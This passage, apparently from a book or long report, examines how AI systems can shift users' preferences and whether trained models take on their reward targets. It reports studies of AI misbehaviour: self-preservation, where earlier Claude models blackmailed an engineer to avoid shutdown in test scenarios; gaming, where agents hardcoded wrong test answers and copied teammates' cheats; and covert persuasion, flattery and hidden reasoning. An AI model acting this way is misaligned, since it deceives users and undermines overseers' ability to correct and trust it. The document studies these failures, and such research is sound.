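An economist could include Clara's reading history in a fixed utility function, as with the football supporter's matches. But this would not settle which of her preferences should count, as Carroll and colleagues note about the equivalent change to their model.

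We cannot settle it from the scores either, just as we could not use sums of money to distinguish the advertised gadget from the novels. Suppose the 6 was for an evening at the cinema and the 4 for an evening at the opera, and one night at the opera changed them to 3 and 9. Many people would be glad that someone had taken her.

### Eight standards compared

Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards that a system could follow when preferences change. The table applies them to Clara, assuming that without the app she would read serious articles and her tastes would not change.

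| Standard | What counts | Choice for Clara | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time** | Her preferences on each day | Outrage | Rewards changing the user |
| **Final** | Her preferences at the end | Outrage | Ignores what she wanted earlier |
| **Initial** | Her preferences at the start | Serious | Can lock in a bad start |
| **Natural shifts** | The preferences she would have had without the app | Serious | Gives up on improving on them |
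| **Constrained real-time** | Her preferences on each day, provided the app does not alter how they develop | Serious | May leave the app little to do |
| **Myopic** | Today's score only | Serious | Can still favour clickbait |
| **Privileged** | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose it |
| **Unambiguous benefit** | Every set of preferences she could come to have | Serious | May allow only inaction |

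The initial standard protects Clara only because she started out preferring serious articles. If she had started out preferring outrage, the app would keep serving it even after she lost interest. The standard can also lead a system to change someone's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

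The last and most cautious standard allows a policy only if it is at least as good as having no system by every set of preferences the user could reach. It then rejects any allowed policy if another is better by some of those preferences and equally good by the rest. By her initial preferences, Clara would lose 2 from a single day of outrage, so the app could only show her what she would have read anyway. If she would otherwise have read nothing, and valued that at zero, the standard would allow both feeds and provide no basis for choosing between them.

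Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either risk encouraging influence that users may not want or are too cautious to be practical. They link the final standard to chatbot training because raters judge an answer after reading it. This may reward a chatbot for flattering raters or hiding information from them. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people often help friends whose wants are changing, even without a theory of how to do it. Their examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would. That depends partly on how easily AI systems can change people.

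### How far AI moves people

A chatbot can be very persuasive once someone is talking to it about an issue. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for positions on British policy in text chats. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing, but the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. Much of their advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply. When the researchers limited an AI system to human-length messages sent at human speed, debaters who had since received extra coaching did just as well.

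*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes American election trials in which a conversation of about six minutes with an AI moved support for a candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale.

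In ordinary use, chatbots have fewer chances to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began covertly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

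The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect, though a broader measure of opinion showed a small shift. The covert chatbot had less effect than the open conversation partly because 40 per cent of its users never encountered the topic. But even among those who did, the effect seems to have been far smaller. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

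The researchers measured the 21-point shift immediately after the conversation, so some of it may soon have faded. In an earlier part of the study, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. About 60 per cent of the difference in opinion between the two groups remained three weeks later.

These results are reassuring about a company that secretly adds an instruction to a general chatbot, but less reassuring about Clara's app. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, whereas the app chooses every article Clara sees. The researchers also gave the chatbot a deliberately restrained instruction and did not train it to find what changed people most.

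People can also change an opinion without changing their final ends. Someone who already wants less poverty may come to support a basic income because a chatbot tells her it reduces poverty. The importance of information in Hackenburg's experiments fits this explanation.

Other studies suggest that persuasion on one question may not reach deeper attitudes. Argyle et al. (2025) found that persuasive AI messages made some people's political views more moderate but had weaker and inconsistent effects on their willingness to grant opponents democratic reciprocity. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but finds no evidence that they could make people more confident. To show that a system had given someone a new final end, researchers would have to correct any false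 beliefs the person held and then apply the persistence test.

### Limits on influence

Some researchers would limit how an AI system may change people's preferences, rather than look for one correct set. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish passing wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only within five limits. The system should not set these layers of preference against one another, do things the person would later reject, change preferences too much, or reduce the accuracy of the factual beliefs that shape them. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

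To apply the limit on change, they compare a person's expected preferences with what they would have been under a baseline, such as little intervention or, in education, a human tutor. If Clara's tastes would otherwise have stayed at 6 and 4, the outrage feed moves them by 3 and 5, a total of 8. A limit of 5 would rule out the outrage feed, but also the night at the opera.

The test of later approval fails in the opposite direction because it uses the person's preferences at the end. Clara, like Daniel, would approve of what had changed her. The limit on conflict between layers might catch the problem if she still wants to be a calm person, but not if that wish has changed too. Kanwal and Tran accept that their approach needs further judgements about which changes count as improvements. This need is the most serious objection to their approach, because those judgements made the choice difficult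 to begin with.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems should represent those judgements directly. A preference ranking records that someone put work before family, but not whether she did so from ambition or under pressure. Information also disappears as it passes between institutions. A user wants connection, but the app measures engagement, the company counts daily users and investors track quarterly revenue. Nguyen similarly says that scores replace richer values.

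"Full-Stack Alignment: Co-Aligning AI and Institutions with Thick Models of Value" proposes "thick models of value", which would record reasons and shared norms and distinguish lasting values from fads and addictions. An assistant with such a model might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. The aim is to align both AI systems and the companies and other institutions that run them with these values.

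Edelman and colleagues describe such models as still mostly theoretical, and Kanwal and Tran object that the proposal offers no mechanism for training a system to follow them. Even a working model would need criteria for what counts as a value. Clara might say that reading about scandals is her duty as a citizen, and classing it as an addiction would overrule her. Edelman and colleagues compare their rules to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what people say. But classing something as an addiction involves more judgment about a person's life than applying a rule of grammar does.

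### When a system holds people back

An assistant that never influenced its user in a new direction could still do harm by tying her to her old preferences. Tomašev and colleagues study this with a model of a whole population. Each user has values *V*, and her assistant has a picture of them, *M*, built from past conversations. The values that would serve her best in current conditions are *E*. Leaving out the influence of other people, these change over time according to

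d*V*/d*t* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

d*M*/d*t* = λ(*V* − *M*)

where α is the assistant's pull on the user, *w* is how quickly she learns from her surroundings and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of her.

If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, the assistant's picture ends up trailing the user by *v*/λ, so it keeps pulling her back towards her past. As a result, she trails behind conditions by

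(*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ)

With α and λ both at 0.1, the default values in the simulations, she falls twice as far behind as she would without an assistant, and six times as far behind if the pull rises to 0.5. She may not notice, because she and her assistant still agree. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that assistants should learn faster and reduce their pull when a user is struggling to adapt.

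In the model, people's influence on one another can also erase differences between communities. If one community is best served by a value of +1 and another by −1, very strong social influence brings both close to 0, which suits neither.

The main objection is that the model treats adapting to current conditions as good. If a society is abandoning its protections for human rights, a citizen may be better off with an assistant that reminds her of what she used to believe. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish harmful change from helpful change. If everyone around Clara made a habit of outrage, an assistant that tracked social norms might help her do the same.

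### Aspirations as a minimum standard

Kazeev and Phan think that, on some questions, AI systems should not try to match people's actual preferences. They argue that people say they want accurate and honest AI but reward chatbots that agree with them. They also point out that many widespread preferences do harm. For instance, about 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe that physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly.

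One proposal is a minimum standard that local preferences could not override. A system should solve the user's actual problem, but only by accurate, honest and lawful means. Beyond that, it could adapt to local customs and to real disagreements, such as how much weight to give family or independence. Requiring honesty also protects users from being deceived for their own good. A system judged only by results might learn to exaggerate how well a medicine works if that makes patients take it more reliably.

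Critics can object that this standard is itself a set of Western values that designers would impose on everyone. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part can be judged by something other than popularity: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether people apply rules predictably. This is convincing for accuracy, since whether a vaccine works does not depend on what people believe about it. It is less convincing for lawfulness, because a government can apply an unjust law predictably. Kazeev and Phan say they are not defending every statute, but someone then has to decide which ones a system should help enforce.

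The standard is also little help in Clara's case. Every outrageous article could be true, honestly presented and legal. The app would then have to be judged on competence, and Kazeev and Phan say that the user's own goal determines what counts as a good result. If Clara's goal is to understand the news, the app should show her serious articles. But if ten days of outrage have changed her goal to catching politicians out, the feed of outrageous articles could count as a success.

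## Do AI systems take on the targets they are trained on?

Clara's news app would learn to show stories that provoke outrage because its training rewarded clicks. It would not follow that the app wanted clicks, outrage or anything else. Designers write the reward function, but training on it produces tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations, and these persist when the app's behavior is no longer being scored.

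Suppose designers train an agent to play a video game by giving it 10 points for reaching a coin, and the coin is always at the far right of the level. An agent that scores well might have learned to pursue the coin, the far right of the level, or the points. The table shows how these agents would differ if the designers changed the game and each agent understood the change.

| What the agent pursues | Coin at the far right | Coin moved to the middle | A switch gives 10 points without the coin |
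|---|---|---|---|
| **The coin** | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | Ignores the switch |
| **The far right** | Takes the coin | Runs past the coin | Ignores the switch |
| **The points** | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | Presses the switch |

### The coin and the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which it starts at the left of each level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

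Researchers use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it. In the follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

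Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin far more reliably when they placed it at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere. The original agent could not learn that the coin mattered and the wall did not, because the two had always appeared together in training.

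In another of Langosco's games, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests, but earned reward only for opening the chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. It still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it was distracted by the pictures at the top of the screen showing the keys it had already collected. The agent behaves much like Mill's miser, who keeps gathering money after it has stopped serving the purpose he first wanted it for.

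Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from a malfunction by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that the agent was pursuing some reward, and the second is that it was following a rule without a goal. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its paths are, on average, more likely under the first explanation than the second. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of over 99.9 per cent that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a reward. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was about 7 per cent. A goal in this sense is whatever best summarises the path, much as utility for Samuelson summarised a person's choices.

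### Reward as a cause and as a goal

The CoinRun agent does not seem to have been pursuing points either, since it earned them by reaching the coin. Alex Turner gave a reason to expect this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues against the assumption that a system trained with rewards must end up with reward as its goal.

His argument depends on how the training works. Suppose an agent goes right with probability

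*p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶿ)

where θ is a number stored inside it. At first θ is 0, so *p* is 0.5. Each time the agent goes right and receives a reward *R*, a simple training rule adds 0.1 × *R* × (1 − *p*) to θ. A reward of 10 adds 0.5, which raises *p* to 0.62. A second reward of 10 adds 0.38 and raises *p* to 0.71. The agent now goes right more often, but nothing inside it has to represent the number 10, and it need not have any idea that it is being scored. For Turner, reward is the tool that shapes the agent, and there is no general reason why the agent should come to care about the tool.

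A reward function therefore describes how the designers will respond to what an agent does, whereas a utility function summarises what the agent chooses. The agent's choices may fit a function other than the reward function, as they did in CoinRun.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets plenty of reward and would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In his example, an agent trained to eat pizza is a reward optimizer if it would rather have the reward and no pizza than the pizza and no reward. The switch in the table offers the same choice.

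In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to a family of training methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a model of the surroundings. For those methods, the argument shows only that reward does not have to become the goal. A capable language model can infer that somebody will grade its answer, and training may reinforce that inference if acting on it earns a higher score. *Returning to ARC*, a post about the risks from future systems, says it is quite possible that developers will end up with models that seek reward, and warns that developers have only crude tools for controlling how a model generalises.

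### Whether language models have preferences of their own

Researchers can ask a language model what it prefers, which they could not do with the CoinRun agent. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives. They then worked out the utilities that best fitted the choices, allowing for some randomness. Larger models chose more consistently, with fewer of the cycles that would expose a person to the money pump. One disturbing result was that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop value systems as they get larger, and that developers should examine and control these systems directly.

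Critics doubted that such answers reveal anything stable. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), tested surveys of models' cultural values and found that the answers changed a great deal with the format of the question. Forced choices can also suggest a preference that a model doesn't express when it is allowed to call the options equal. Suppose a model picks the Japanese patient over the American in 60 of 100 forced choices, but says that the two lives are worth the same in 98 of 100 cases where it is allowed to. The forced choices would still yield an exchange rate between the lives.

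Random answers would not be consistent across many pairs, so the consistency still needs explaining. A model could be consistent because it has values, or because it has learned how a certain sort of person would answer. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), develops the second idea and applies it to people as well. It argues that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. They ask, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like this. A woman may answer one way as a judge in court and another as a mother at breakfast, without consulting a ranking that covers both.

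In this theory preferences are endogenous from the start, because experience and culture supply the patterns. Leibo and colleagues accept that people respond to incentives, but claim that pattern completion explains those responses more simply, because the modeller doesn't have to invent a set of payoffs. That simplicity is questionable, because a theory in which behaviour depends on the whole context can fit almost any behaviour afterwards, as can a utility function that depends on an unmeasured history. The theory needs to predict in advance which features of a situation will matter.

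An earlier version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), does make a prediction of this sort about AI. It says that when language models fail, they seem to have forgotten which role they are meant to play. It contrasts these models, which learned by imitating people, with the reward maximisers that safety researchers had once expected. That contrast is less sharp now that developers train models heavily with rewards, but the remark about roles has some support. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested a model made by their company, Anthropic, in a story that gave it a chance to sabotage research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, although the name should make no difference to a system guided by one set of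 values.

### Training that carried over and training that did not

Kutasov and colleagues were trying to fix a known problem. In invented scenarios, earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. One model reasoned that its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests and that it could not do so once switched off. If that reasoning is a fair guide, survival was an instrumental end, and the final end was a goal someone had written into the instructions.

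The obvious fix was to train the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior across three tests after different kinds of training. A token is a short piece of text, often a word.

| Training material | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **None added** | – | 22% |
| **Near-copies of the tests, in which the AI declines to misbehave** | 30 million tokens | 15% |
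| **Near-copies in which it also reasons about its ethics** | About 30 million | 3% |
| **More of the same** | About 85 million | 1% |
| **Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas** | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone did little, even though each showed the AI resisting almost the same temptation as in the tests. Examples that included the AI's reasons did much more. The advice worked as well as 28 times as much material that closely resembled the tests, even though in the advice the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. The quality of the reasoning mattered here too. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

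Training on advice also did better on the persistence test. Training on near-copies lowered the scores on the tests but did not improve the model's behaviour in separate audits. The model trained on advice did best in an older version of those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near-copies, almost never used blackmail in the tests, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

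Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Together, these cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment, though none of them were about blackmail. The improvement survived a further round of training with rewards, but that round rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction. A harder test would be to reward the model for something else, or for cheating, and measure how much of the improvement remained. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where its training encourages cheating.

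Their successes also came from trying many variants. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was more pessimistic about such work at the same company overall. He wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

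Some narrower faults seem easier to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training to reduce ten common failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But a model has to generalize less to go from one test of deception to another than to go from giving advice to refusing blackmail.

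### Cheating that spread between agents

Models can also change their behaviour without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests contained a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to get round the tests and to report any task they could not complete. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated, for example by writing code that returned the test's wrong answer. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

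The agents' beliefs about what was allowed seem to have mattered more than knowing how to cheat. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, only 12 of 60 cheated, up from 4 of 60. One sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, although they had seen nobody else do it. In one experiment with an unmarked cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2.

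The habit carried over to a second problem, which Vaid gave agents in the same conversation with an empty record. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat the first time, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record. But the agents could still see the first problem in the conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Most of the effect therefore fails the persistence test. It is more like the football win that brings the nation to mind than the Spanish conscripts' lasting attachment.

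In Leibo and colleagues' theory, people follow explicit rules by keeping them in mind, but learn implicit norms through experience and store them in long-term memory. Similarly, Vaid's agents had fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so whatever they picked up from their teammates could exist only in the text they were reading, while Kutasov's training changed the weights.

The models still showed lasting dispositions in how differently they reacted. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Training probably explains some of the difference, though the ranking of models may depend on the task. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than its OpenAI rival.

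### How far the comparison with people goes

Langosco and colleagues compare training to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced creatures who care about food and love. *Two notions of a goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this comparison is unhelpful because people are born with few specific aims and learn the rest from feedback during their lives. Upbringing is the closer parallel to training. A cadet and a language model can both learn to behave well in the situations their instructors check, and the instructors have to look beyond those situations to find out what else they learned.

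But a regiment can only control what happens to a recruit, who may resent it, as the children of German immigrants seem to have resented the language ban. Training directly adjusts the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and the model has no home life outside training. Developers can also train two identical copies of a model on different material and compare the results, which an army cannot do with a cadet. This makes the evidence from Kutasov's experiments cleaner than almost any evidence about regiments or nations.

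People go on learning while they act, so it is informative if a man still feels Spanish twenty years after leaving the army. *Two notions of a goal* points out that a model whose training has ended only acts and no longer learns. Its developers would therefore learn nothing by waiting a year to see whether a goal lasts. They have to test the model in unfamiliar situations, or train it further on something else and see whether the goal remains.

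None of these tests shows that a model wants anything for its own sake. A model that refuses blackmail in a hundred new scenarios may value honesty, or it may have thoroughly learned what the character called Claude would do. Its explanations are not enough to decide between these possibilities, because a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour. Lindsey reports growing concern that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which is one reason his team wants to examine their internal workings directly.

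Examining an agent's internal parts does not always give a single answer about its target either. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose its moves and another that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The second part's estimates were highest near the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no real difference to them. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. If the agent had been seeking what it rated most highly, it should have stopped there. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept running right.
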